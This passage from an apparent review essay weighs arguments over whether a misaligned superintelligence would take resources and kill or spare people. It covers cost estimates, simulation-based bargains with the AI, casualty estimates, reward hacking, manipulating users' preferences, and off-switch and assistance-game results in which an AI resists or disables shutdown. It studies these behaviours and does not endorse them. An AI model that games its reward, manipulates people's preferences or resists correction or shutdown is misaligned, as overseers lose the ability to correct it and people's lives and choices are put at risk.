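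He is right to compare extreme with moderate resources, and the comparison refutes the claim that almost any goal, however modest, leads to taking everything. He is less convincing about open-ended goals. Pursuing extreme resources is risky for a weak AI, but Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind one that could take what people own with little danger to itself. And as Yudkowsky argued, if an AI has a hundred preferences, a single open-ended one is enough to give it a reason to keep acquiring resources. It is still unknown whether training would leave an AI with such a preference.

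### Whether an agent has to keep its goals

Gallow found some support for goal preservation, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires it. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable steps towards one's ends) from ends-rationality (having good reasons for the ends themselves), and instrumental convergence concerns only means-rationality.

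In their example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever anyone offers it to her. She gives up the goal on Monday night, and when a friend offers her cake on Tuesday, she declines. She had the goal on Monday, but there was no cake to refuse, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal. They conclude that she never fails to take the steps that a goal she has requires, and they call this the timing problem.

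A critic in an online discussion of the paper proposed a similar case. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic argued that choosing not to press it is a mistake she makes on the first day, while she still wants a blue wall, because keeping the goal is one of the steps she needs to take.

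Another commenter put the difference in mathematical terms. Let V be how much an agent values the state of the world on a given day. It could plan by maximising the expected value of either of these sums:

- Σ V<sub>today</sub>(state on day t), which judges every future day by its present values;
- Σ V<sub>t</sub>(state on day t), which judges each day by whatever values it will have then.

An agent that judged outcomes by its current values would press the button, but one that used its later values would have no reason to, and might even rewrite its goals to make them trivially easy to satisfy. An expected-utility maximiser in the usual sense judges the future by a fixed scale, so the critics are right about the kind of agent that Bostrom and Omohundro describe.

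In the discussion, Southan stressed that the paper makes a narrow claim and does not predict that AIs will abandon their goals. He found it plausible that they might keep them for reasons other than instrumental rationality alone. The timing problem therefore concerns what counts as irrational, and it gives people little reassurance. An AI that let its goals drift could also end up with worse ones.

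### Missing scruples and small risks

Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has scruples. Someone who cared only about money and was sure of not being caught might well rob it. So the example doesn't show that an AI indifferent to people would hold back, and Thorstad doesn't claim that it would. He argues that those who predict catastrophe have to show that AIs would be that indifferent, and he thinks they haven't.

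In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people in them. But states also hold back because wars are expensive. The United States took far more tribal land by force once it had a standing army, so modest concern for others may not restrain a state once force becomes easier to use. The reply that scruples must be present and strong enough therefore succeeds against any attempt to reassure people by comparing AIs with ordinary humans, but it doesn't show that AIs will lack scruples.

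Gallow warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. This distinction is a good answer to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, but it is a poor reason to build a superintelligence. Even a small bias might matter when so much is at stake, and no airline would fly a plane that had a one-in-a-hundred chance of crashing. Gallow's model can't be used to tell whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a billion, because he found no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions that a real AI would face.

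Thorstad's third claim, that a wide range of agents would probably seek catastrophic amounts of power, is also stronger than a disaster would require. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the argument Thorstad examines, claims only that some misaligned systems would seek power over people, and that the problem would grow until humanity had lost control. A single system that could overpower everyone else could cause a disaster even if most other AIs would leave people alone.

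## The case that people would be cheap enough to spare

Christiano puts the chance that a takeover by a misaligned AI would kill billions of people at about 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares put it much higher. Christiano and Greenblatt doubt the higher estimate because they think such an AI would probably have some small reason to spare people. Sparing them would take few of the AI's resources. That does not itself give the AI a reason to do it, as Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault showed, but the fewer resources it takes, the weaker the reason can be.

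### What it would cost to leave people alive

The smallest item is the energy that human bodies use, which Yudkowsky put at 800 gigawatts in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*. The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so the share is:

(8 × 10¹¹) ÷ (3.8 × 10²⁶) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵

Eight billion people need about 800 billion watts of food energy, at 100 watts each, which is about one part in 480 trillion of the Sun's output. People also need heating, transport and factories, but all the power humanity uses today, 18 trillion watts, is still only one part in 21 trillion of that output. Their bodies would also add little to an AI's stock of material. At 60 kilograms each, eight billion people weigh about 480 million tonnes, or one part in 12 trillion of the Earth's mass.

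Keeping the Earth's natural sunlight would take more resources. Yudkowsky's figure of one part in 2.2 billion assumes that the hole in the AI's shell of collectors always faces Earth. *Welfare Biology and AI* (Drescher, 2026) considers a swarm of separate collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun. Because Earth moves, the gap would have to travel round the Sun once a year. If the collectors couldn't steer, the AI would have to keep them out of the whole ring where they could ever block Earth's light. The ring would be only 0.005 degrees wide, but it would take up about one part in 25,000 of the sphere, some 90,000 times as much as the moving hole. Collectors with engines could move out of the way instead, but they would be heavier and take longer to build.

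Both of Drescher's figures are probably too low, because they treat the Sun as a point of light. The Sun is over a hundred times as wide as Earth, so a gap at Mercury's distance would have to be about 850,000 kilometres across to leave the whole Sun visible from Earth. Most of the light passing through would miss Earth, and the AI would need more collectors further out to catch it. Closing the gap and lighting Earth with lamps might take fewer resources. With any of these designs, the AI would also have to keep the goal of giving Earth daylight. Drescher points out that if it stopped maintaining the swarm, broken collectors would drift into the gap.

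The argument so far concerns a single star, but an AI that planned to settle other galaxies would lose more from any delay in setting out. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that cosmic expansion puts three galaxies out of reach each year, or one part in five billion of everything reachable. If alien civilisations were expanding towards us, they would also claim some of the space first. Matolcsi puts the total loss in that case at no more than one part in 100 million a year, since such aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away.

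Keeping people alive would delay the AI because the fastest way to grow might be to turn Earth into a factory. Factories give off heat, and Drescher calculates that waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would warm the planet by about 0.7°C. That much heat is roughly 95 times the energy humanity uses now. Ten doublings of today's energy use would warm the planet by around 7°C, and further doublings would quickly add more. To avoid this warming, an AI would have to build more slowly or move its industry into space sooner.

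Christiano guesses that sparing people would delay the AI by about a month, and Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year. On Ord's figures, the AI would lose one part in 60 billion of the universe it could otherwise reach if it were delayed by a month. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put the total gain from killing people at between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of the AI's resources.

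Some ways of keeping people alive would take even fewer resources. Greenblatt thinks an AI with very little concern for people might boil the oceans and keep everyone in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which he thinks could take about one trillionth of its resources. He counts this as survival only if they would agree to it.

### How little an AI would have to care

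The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, and a trillionth of that is $100. Christiano notes that most societies would happily spend a larger share than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or honouring gods whose existence they doubt. If sparing humanity would take so small a share of an AI's resources, even a very weak wish for people to survive could outweigh everything the AI would gain by killing them. A very weak wish to be rid of them could also be decisive, because the AI would lose almost nothing by acting on it.

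The loss from delay looks larger when counted in stars. An AI that waited a month would lose a quarter of a galaxy, or about 25 billion stars if a typical galaxy has 100 billion. That is three stars for every person alive. A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that scores each human death at −1 and each star it puts to use at +1,000. This AI would lose eight billion points by killing everyone, as many as it would gain from eight million stars. On Ord's figures, it would wait only about 14 minutes to avoid that loss, though the reader expected it to slow its expansion for people's sake. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each life at more than three stars.

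Slight care is therefore enough for some AIs and not for others. An AI that divided its resources among many aims, as people do, could set aside a billionth for humanity with little loss to its other aims. One that added up the value of lives and stars on a single scale would have to value each life quite highly to spare people. An AI's goal can also affect how much it would give up by sparing people in other ways. So even if humanity needed only a billionth of an AI's resources, that would not settle what the AI would do.

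### Traits left by training

Christiano argues that training might well leave an AI with some concern for people. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and he thinks they would spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want, even creatures that can do nothing for them in return. Humans evolved without anyone aiming to make them kind, whereas AI developers train their systems to imitate people, many of them kind, and to treat users well. Anyone confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on people has to explain why it would be a million times less kind than humans.

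He adds that an AI with many unrelated preferences has many chances to end up with one that includes some concern for people. If it has a hundred independent preferences, each with a 2% chance of including such concern, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But the preferences may not be independent, because one training process would produce them all, and whatever kept concern for people out of one might keep it out of the rest.

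Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depended on a series of accidents. People's ancestors lived among relatives, needed to exchange favours, and understood others by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano replies that if so many separate things made humans kinder, kindness looks less like a fluke, since different things could make another sort of mind kind. He concedes that evolution shaped people's feelings before they were clever enough to work out when kindness didn't benefit them, whereas developers go on training an AI as it gets smarter. He thinks this continued training would erode the AI's kindness only if kindness were a real handicap in training.

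Even if Christiano is right that human kindness is no fluke, it is still a single example. It makes it hard to defend near-certainty that an AI would have no concern for people, but it can't show that an AI trained in a completely different way would have any.

### Payment from somewhere else

An AI with no concern for people might still keep them alive if somebody paid it to. People could not rely on a promise from it to spare them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page of their book's supplement, that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep a promise to people who could not punish it for breaking one. The payment would have to come from someone more powerful than humans.

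Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store scans of human brains in case it later met an alien civilisation willing to buy them. Kind buyers might bring the people back and give them somewhere to live. He still counts this as everyone dying, since the AI would have destroyed their bodies and left them dependent on the goodwill of strangers.

Greenblatt also considers acausal trade, a bargain between parties who never communicate. Each predicts what the other would do in return and acts on the prediction. For instance, a distant civilisation that cared about people might make paperclips for AIs it expected to spare their creators. Soares objects that such a civilisation could use the same resources to get many other things it valued. The AI would also have to believe that the paperclips were being made, even though it could never see them.

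Matolcsi's proposal, the most detailed of this kind, relies on simulations. Suppose humanity builds an AI that shares its aims, then settles much of the universe. Our descendants could then run many convincing simulations of societies about to build their first superintelligence. When an AI took over one of these simulated worlds, our descendants would reward it with ten real planets if it left people alone and permanently altered its own code so that it could never harm them. If it didn't, it would get at most a computer server to run on.

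An AI that had just taken over our own world could not be sure whether it was in one of these simulations. By sparing people, it would lose one planet if its world was real and gain ten if it was not. If p is the probability that it is in such a simulation, and it values planets equally, it should spare people when:

10 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

This is true whenever p is greater than one in eleven. Delay makes the real loss much larger than one planet, but Matolcsi expects enough people to contribute to a larger reward. He has pledged his own resources to the scheme if he survives and has any.

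Soares doubts that our descendants would have enough to trade. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history divides into countless versions, and humanity might solve the alignment problem in some and fail in others. If success required 75 coincidences, each with even odds, humanity would survive in only about one version in 4 × 10²². Even if the survivors gave everything they owned, they would struggle to buy a single star for the people in the other versions. Matolcsi replies that the relevant odds of success are those of a civilisation roughly like ours two centuries ago, which he thinks are far better.

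Soares also raises an objection that is harder to answer. An AI that suspected it was in a simulation would have to guess what the simulators wanted, and he sees no particular reason for them to reward mercy rather than, say, filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi thinks humanity's descendants are the people most likely to simulate this moment in history. But he admits that an AI might see too many other possibilities, or refuse to give up a real planet for the sake of simulators it has never seen. A few people already accept the reasoning, but that is little evidence that an AI would.

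### The dispute over pseudokindness

Soares has a more basic objection. He agrees that an AI that devoted a trillionth of its resources to people's preferences "in precisely the right way" might well give them an enjoyable future, but he doubts that an AI with some general willingness to spend a little on what weak creatures want would have the form of it that people need. He calls this willingness "pseudokindness" because he thinks "kindness" carries too many human assumptions.

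Soares thinks that if such an AI granted everyone's wishes, only the most careful people would end up alive and well. Babies are a harder case, because the AI would have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences included letting the baby grow up. An AI could also do what people want at each step and still leave them in a state they would have rejected if they had seen it at the start. Soares thinks preventing all of this would take most of the work of fully aligning an AI.

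He doubts that humans themselves are pseudokind. He might spend $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but he would rather spend it helping them grow wiser and learn the meaning of friendship, if $5 could do that. An AI with a slight interest in people might similarly improve them by its own standards, and end up caring for a facsimile of humanity.

Christiano thinks this misdescribes how people help others. Someone who wants to help a weaker creature, and finds that it hates the help, will usually try something else. People can tell that others don't want to be murdered without solving the philosophy of preference. Another participant in the discussion suggested that an AI unsure how to help could leave people alone. Christiano's answer is convincing for an AI that wants people to have what they want, since it could ask them, but it doesn't apply to an AI that likes some feature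 of people, such as their smiles, and could produce more of that feature without them.

The exchange made Soares think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing people alive and warp them to suit its preferences, rather than kill them. This moves him closer to Christiano on whether people would survive, but hardly makes the outcome more attractive. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's posts thought an AI's interest in people could lead to something worse than death.

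### When sparing people would be expensive

The argument that sparing people would take few resources applies to an AI that already has complete control and plenty of time. During a takeover, an AI might have neither. Christiano expects a relatively weak AI to be more dangerous at this stage than a stronger one, because it might have to threaten or kill people to keep them from stopping it. Greenblatt adds that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and that if there were many rogue AIs, one of them might gain from releasing a pandemic. But an AI that still needed human allies would have some reason to limit the deaths.

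Competition between AIs could make sparing people a larger sacrifice, even after people had lost control. Two equally powerful AIs might each have industries that double in size every month. If one paused for a month to protect Earth's climate, its rival would become twice as large as it, and its share of the total would fall from a half to a third. It would lose a third of what it would otherwise have had, whereas an AI with no competitors would lose a billionth or less. The two could agree to slow down together, but only if each could trust the other to do so.

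Impatience could have a similar effect. If an AI valued everything 5% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the total value it could get by about 0.4%, millions of times the loss to a patient AI. Greenblatt thinks most forms of impatience would also make a takeover less likely, since an impatient AI has less to gain from the distant future and more reason to accept a deal with people now.

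An AI might also slightly prefer to keep people alive but never act on that preference. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations rarely act on their smallest priorities, even when doing so would take few resources. He thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion would probably do better, but he isn't certain.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt combines these possibilities into an estimate of what would happen to people if misaligned AIs took over. Every number in it is his own judgement, and he calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

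| Step | Greenblatt's guess |
|---|---|
| The AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive | 85% |
| A small motive would not be enough | 20% |
| A small motive exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8) | about 70% |
| Industrial growth kills a large share of people | 25% (extinction 15%) |
| AIs that actively want people dead kill many of them | 8% (extinction 4%) |
| The takeover itself causes extinction, if industrial growth has not | 5% |
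| Extinction from any cause | about 25% |
| Average share of people who die | about 50% |

The risk from industrial growth is a little lower than the 70% suggests. Greenblatt gives a 30% chance that AIs would care about people much more than slightly, which would override most of the obstacles, and some AIs might not want rapid growth at all. He gets his final figure of about 50% by adding the 25% chance that everyone dies to the deaths he expects in the other 75% of cases, where about 35% of people die on average (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5). He counts someone as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their consent, so his figures include some of the outcomes that worry Soares.

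The result depends heavily on the 85% chance that the AI cares at least slightly about people. The reader who proposed the AI with a score for each death put that chance at no more than 10–15%. Replacing 85% with 12% in the first row lowers the chance that a small motive exists and is enough from about 70% to about 10%. No experiment has measured the probability of slight care for a superintelligence, and most of the disagreement between Greenblatt and Yudkowsky is about it.

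Levin, who replied to Greenblatt in 2026, thinks the death toll would be much closer to all or nothing. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back desperately, and they would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. Levin compares this to fatal airliner accidents, which often kill everyone on board but seldom kill about half. An AI able to kill half of humanity could probably kill the rest. Hospitals, armies and power grids also tend to protect people well until those systems collapse.

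Levin gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant. These figures include the possibility that no AI takes over. If an AI does take over, Levin expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

An average of 50% could mean an even chance that nearly everyone dies, so it is compatible with an all-or-nothing outcome. The two disagree more seriously about whether people could resist strongly enough to give an AI a reason to eliminate them. Levin's argument is persuasive for an AI that is still fighting for control. It has less force against Greenblatt's figures for industrial growth, because there Greenblatt assumes that the AIs already hold effectively all power and could contain any resistance with very little effort.

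## The case that an AI serving human ends would gather resources without consuming people

Greenblatt's estimates concern AIs that mostly want other things and might leave people a billionth of what they own. An AI that wanted people to flourish would want to use the rest for that too, just as the warden of the bird reserve wants more land and a bigger budget. Arbital compares four very different goals: making paperclips, making diamonds, building a happy civilisation across many galaxies, and keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible. For each goal, almost any plan could be slightly improved by using one more joule of energy. For example, a bigger fortress would make the button a little safer.

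A helpful AI also has the same reason to stay in existence as Omohundro's chess robot. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Russell's explanation that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

Gathering resources is therefore not a sign of hostility. Arbital describes a traveller who lands on an unknown planet and finds metal pipes and superconducting cables. She could infer that intelligent beings had laid them, because nearly any large project has to move matter and energy around, but she couldn't tell what the project was for. Solar collectors around the Sun would be equally weak evidence of whether their owner cared about people, though a gap that let sunlight reach Earth would be encouraging.

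People would be much safer with an AI that values them for their own sake than with one that only has a use for them. Someone who loves a particular oak will not cut it down for timber, even though most other people would. A paperclip maximiser might also leave a working paperclip factory standing, but only until the factory had made all the paperclips it was going to make.

### A goal with two terms

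Suppose an AI cares about the people now alive and also about everything else that resources can buy. Its objective might be:

U = w × P + v × R

Here P is the welfare of existing people and w is the weight the AI gives it. R is the number of units of resources left for other purposes, and v is the value the AI gets from each unit. Let P be 100 if people live well and 0 if they are dead, and let w be 1. The AI controls a million units, and people's bodies and everything they live on make up one of them.

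| | Other uses worth 1 per unit | Other uses worth 200 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| People live | 100 + 999,999 = 1,000,099 | 100 + 199,999,800 = 199,999,900 |
| The AI uses people up | 1,000,000 | 200,000,000 |

In the first column, the AI gains one point by using people up and loses 100, so its total falls by 99. If using people up frees c units of resources, it lowers the total whenever w × P is greater than v × c. The AI's total wealth makes no difference. With a billion units instead of a million, it would still gain one point and lose 100. An indifferent AI has a w of zero, so any gain in resources from using people up would raise its total.

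In the second column the AI cares about people exactly as much as before, but it has found a use for matter that is 200 times as good, and now it does better without them. Whether this could happen to an AI that served people depends on what the second term contains. If it contains only hospitals, parks and concert halls for the same people, it is worth nothing once they are gone, and using them up would be like melting down the patients to extend the hospital. The danger comes from things that the AI values whether or not present-day people are there to enjoy them. (The table also assumes that the millionth unit is worth as much as the first, which is a separate dispute.)

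### Goals that miss what their makers meant

Russell describes a machine that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials. Its makers were thinking of patients, and they wanted speed because someone dies of cancer every 3.5 seconds. But the goal they gave the machine covers only the cure and the speed, with no term for people's welfare.

They could have told it to minimise deaths from cancer, which would rule out the tumours. But that goal would reward the machine for killing people in some other way first, since the dead can't get cancer.

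Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best. It suggested sensible research strategies and refused to infect anyone. This is good evidence that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, but it leaves open whether it would act on that understanding. An AI can also go wrong without misunderstanding anyone, because developers often train systems by scoring their behaviour, and the score can differ from what they want. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for having as few visibly dry tomatoes as possible. It stopped watering and put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any dry tomatoes.

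An AI trained to win people's approval might take a similar shortcut by flattering them or changing what they want. Neth (2025) notes in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI assistant might have an incentive to make its owner's preferences easier to satisfy. Russell has the same worry about social media algorithms that maximise engagement.

The AI might also manufacture the approval by creating minds that are easy to please. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that designers could give a digital mind preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. An AI that counted satisfied preferences could fill its computers with such minds and would never have to do anything else for them. Existing people want things that are harder to provide, such as happy children and quiet neighbours, so using the same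 electricity for them would satisfy fewer preferences.

### Replacing people with better-off beings

In these cases the makers chose the wrong goal or the wrong score. But people could also die if an AI pursued a goal that many philosophers have defended. In its simplest form, traditional utilitarianism holds that an act is right if no available alternative would produce a greater total of well-being minus suffering. The philosopher Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that many of his colleagues rejected the theory partly because it seemed to permit painlessly killing everyone if equally happy people replaced them.

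Knutsson (2017) discusses this replacement argument in *The World Destruction Argument*. In one version, someone can kill everyone on Earth and replace them with genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines, which would make the sum of future well-being slightly greater. In another, the world is already a paradise without suffering, but the replacements would be slightly better off. Traditional utilitarianism implies that killing everyone would be right in both cases.

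Shulman and Bostrom explain why the replacements might be much better off. They consider a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of life instead of one, so the energy that now supports eight billion people would support 960 billion digital minds. Each might also be happier. There is an evolutionary reason for pain to be stronger than pleasure, since an animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every chance of having young, while no single meal does it nearly as much good. Engineers could design minds without that imbalance.

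If those minds were conscious and their lives were good, this AI would have created something of great value. It could put most of them elsewhere in the galaxy and leave Earth alone, but an AI that strictly maximised the total would seek Earth's energy too. Under the two-term objective, it would gain 120 points for every point it lost.

An AI that aimed only to reduce suffering could be just as deadly. Under negative utilitarianism, which Knutsson defends, the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering. Critics object that this would make it right to kill everyone in a paradise to prevent one brief, mild pain. Knutsson answers that traditional utilitarianism is at least as vulnerable to such objections. He finds killing to prevent something terrible less objectionable than killing to make room for extra happiness.

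Utilitarians have several replies to such objections. Some say the conclusion isn't so bad. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a Swedish utilitarian, has written warmly about humanity stepping down for wiser successors, and imagines a night sky in which every light is a blissful robot. (Knutsson notes that he may mean a peaceful and gradual change.) Others say that killing people is very unlikely to produce the best results in practice, or that people do better by following ordinary moral rules than by calculating the consequences each time. These last two replies work quite well for humans, who would probably make mistakes in replacing humanity or deceive themselves about the benefits. They are much less reassuring about a superintelligence, which might replace humanity competently and calculate the benefits correctly.

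A kind AI might also decide to replace existing beings after thinking further about what kindness involves. In the debate over pseudokindness, Soares said he would rather help fish to become wiser than give them what they want. One participant went further and expected that, on reflection, he would no longer give special consideration to beings already alive. Christiano called this impartial optimisation, because it treats existing creatures the same as those that someone might create, and might not leave them even a trillionth of the resources. He thought such impartiality was very rare outside utilitarianism, and doubted that people would give up 99% of their kindness to existing beings if they had longer to think.

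The participant replied that impartiality wasn't really his point. People once cared about gods in the sky, he said, and stopped when they came to think there were none. He suspected that "preference" might turn out to be a similarly confused idea, in which case nobody could predict what a reflective AI would care about. Christiano is probably right that most people think they owe something to their living neighbours that they don't owe to hypothetical ones. But an AI that reasoned its way to a moral theory might not share that view.

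### Using some people for the sake of others

An AI could give every living person great weight and still consume some of them. In a thought experiment that philosophers discuss, a doctor can kill one patient and use her organs to save five. Tännsjö accepts that the doctor should do it if there are no bad side effects, but the idea horrifies most people.

Suppose the makers of the machine in Russell's example correct it so that it counts every human life equally. It then discovers that 100,000 fatal experiments would bring the cancer cure forward by a month. Cancer kills one person every 3.5 seconds, or about 740,000 a month, so the machine runs the experiments and saves a net 640,000 lives. It works for people's benefit throughout and would not wipe out humanity, but it still uses 100,000 people as laboratory supplies.

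### Extra weight, firm limits and consent

The simplest protection against replacement is to give existing people extra weight. A weight of 1,000 would protect them against digital minds that get 120 times as much life from the same energy, but not if each of those minds was also 100 times as happy, because their advantage would then be 12,000. Extra weight also would not protect the people in the fatal experiments, because the people whom the experiments save already exist too and would get the same weight.

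A firm constraint, such as a rule against killing, has no such breaking point because the AI doesn't add it into the total. But Arbital warns that when designers forbid an AI's favourite plan, it may switch to the most similar plan they forgot to forbid. An AI required to have an off-switch might build a successor without one, and an AI forbidden to kill might discourage people from having children until nobody was left. Nearly everything an AI could do, including building a road, carries a small chance of killing someone, so its designers would have to decide how much risk to allow. Even a rule that the AI must let people switch it off is hard to write. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that agents meeting some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so.

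People could also lose out without anyone breaking a rule against harming them. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds with stronger needs might have a better claim to public money and natural resources, which would reduce the share that humans could fairly keep. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* describes a compromise that gives digital minds nearly everything and reserves a little for humans. If digital minds made the economy 10,000 times larger, humans could keep a thousandth of it and be ten times as rich as before. An AI that strictly maximised total welfare would still have reason to take that thousandth, so the compromise needs a firm rule protecting it.

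Requiring consent would prevent more of these outcomes than extra weight or a ban on killing. Hardly anyone would agree to a tumour, and people could refuse to make way for digital minds. It would also let people accept such an outcome if they wanted to. Another participant in the debate with Christiano said he might be content for an AI to end copies of himself if it had a better use for the resources, because he already endorsed that, but he would probably keep alive anyone who preferred to go on living.

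However, an AI that could change what people want could get them to consent to almost anything, so the value of their consent depends on how the AI obtains it. Babies can't consent at all, and no plan to alter the climate will ever have everyone's consent. So an AI would often have to act on its best guess about what people want, and it would need some reason to stop when they objected.

### An AI that doesn't know what people want

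Russell proposes building AIs that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from how people behave. Researchers call this an assistance game. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot take turns acting to achieve the human's objective, which only the human knows at first.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a very small game of this kind to study whether a robot would let someone switch it off. The robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a human, and it has three choices:

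- It can act at once, bypassing the human, and get whatever the action is worth to her.
- It can switch itself off and get zero.
- It can propose the action and wait. If she allows it, the robot gets what the action is worth to her, and if she switches the robot off, it gets zero.

Neth retells Russell's example of a robot, Rob, deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. In the first row below, Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. So there is a 60% chance that she would like it, and if she does, it is worth 30 on average.

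| What Rob thinks the hotel is worth to Alice | Book at once | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 | 0.5 |
| Exactly 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

When Rob leans towards booking, the gain from asking is the chance that the hotel would be bad for Alice multiplied by how bad it would then be on average. In the first row that is 0.4 × 20 = 8, and in the second, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human allows exactly those actions that are not bad for her, the robot never does worse by waiting. It does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

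Unlike the chess robot, which locked its owner out, Rob wants to keep the off-switch working, because Alice will use it only to save him from a mistake by his own standards. If an AI like Rob considered giving everyone tumours, it would see some chance that people would hate having them, so it would ask first, and they would refuse.

Designers can't simply make an AI as uncertain as possible about what people want. A robot that has no idea what Alice wants can't work out which hotels to suggest, or even that it should ask her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating a robot's uncertainty gives it more incentive to wait but reduces the good it does, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

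### When the AI stops deferring

If Rob is certain that the hotel is worth 40, he has nothing to learn from Alice. Suppose there is a 1% chance that she refuses by mistake. Asking is then worth 0.99 × 40 = 39.6, so Rob books without asking. This can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off-switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But an overconfident superintelligence might wrongly deny all of humanity an off-switch for the same reason.

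Neth shows that near-certainty can be enough for Rob to stop asking Alice what she wants. Let e be the chance that Alice's answer misrepresents what she wants, because she is lying, fooling herself, or speaking on a bad line. In the second row of the table, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, which falls below 40 once e exceeds about 1.2%. In the first row, asking is worth 18 − 26e, so Rob keeps asking until nearly a third of her answers are misleading. An AI that is really unsure what people want will therefore tolerate many more misleading answers than one that is nearly sure.

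In the second row, Rob could still listen to Alice, but he might then ignore her. Neth considers a much larger decision, also borrowed from Russell, about a plan that would stop climate change but turn the sky orange for ever. An AI might go ahead without asking if it was fairly confident that people would accept the trade and knew that they often misreport their wishes. Russell's approach was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly at the start. Neth objects that they would have to give the AI sensible starting beliefs about those preferences, which he says is presumably just as hard.

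Neth also questions whether an AI would always want to learn. The proof assumes that it maximises expected utility, but an AI that gave extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do, might sometimes prefer not to hear Alice's answer in case it was misleading. These objections refute the claim that such an AI would always defer. They are much weaker against the idea that uncertainty makes deference more likely, which Neth accepts might still hold most of the time.

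A wrong model of people is more dangerous than a noisy one. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied a robot that infers what a human cares about from her orders, and found that it obeys less than it should if its model leaves out something she cares about. Suppose the cancer machine's model of people includes how long they live but not whether they mind being ill. If the tumours would lengthen the average life, no preference in the model could explain why people refuse them, so the machine would have to conclude that they were making a mistake. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, so the paper recommends erring towards a model with too many features.

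*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that sets out to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It doesn't know which colour that is, so it has good reason to study people's reactions. However much it learned about colours, it would never find out that people don't want the paperclips.

Even an AI with a good model might not let people switch it off if it could learn from them in some other way. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that is unsure which of several goals is right. Suppose two equally likely goals remain and people are about to switch the AI off. A compromise between the goals would score 4 out of 10 whichever was right. People know the right goal and would score 7 without the AI's help, so the AI does better by letting them switch it off than by compromising. But if it could stay on, watch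 people until it had worked out the right goal, and then pursue that goal with its greater abilities, it might score 10, so it would resist being switched off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this gap. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, and they noted that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. Ten years later, *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists the absence of other sources among the conditions for deference.

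How much harm an AI would do by no longer deferring to people once it had finished learning depends on what it would then believe. If it correctly understood what people want, including to stay alive and have a say in what happens to them, they would lose little. Arbital agrees that developers who could guarantee this would have reduced the alignment problem to building that AI, but says that nobody has yet found a way to specify starting beliefs that would lead to this understanding. With the wrong starting beliefs, the AI would study people carefully, reach the wrong conclusion and see no further reason to let anyone correct it.

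## What the mathematical results on power-seeking prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued mainly from examples such as the chess robot. Several researchers have since tried to prove that the same reasoning holds for a wide range of agents, by describing a simplified world mathematically and working out what an ideal agent would do in it. Critics such as Thorstad do not dispute the proofs, but they doubt that real AI systems would resemble the agents in them or that the behaviour the theorems describe would lead to disaster.

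### An agent that doesn't care about a region

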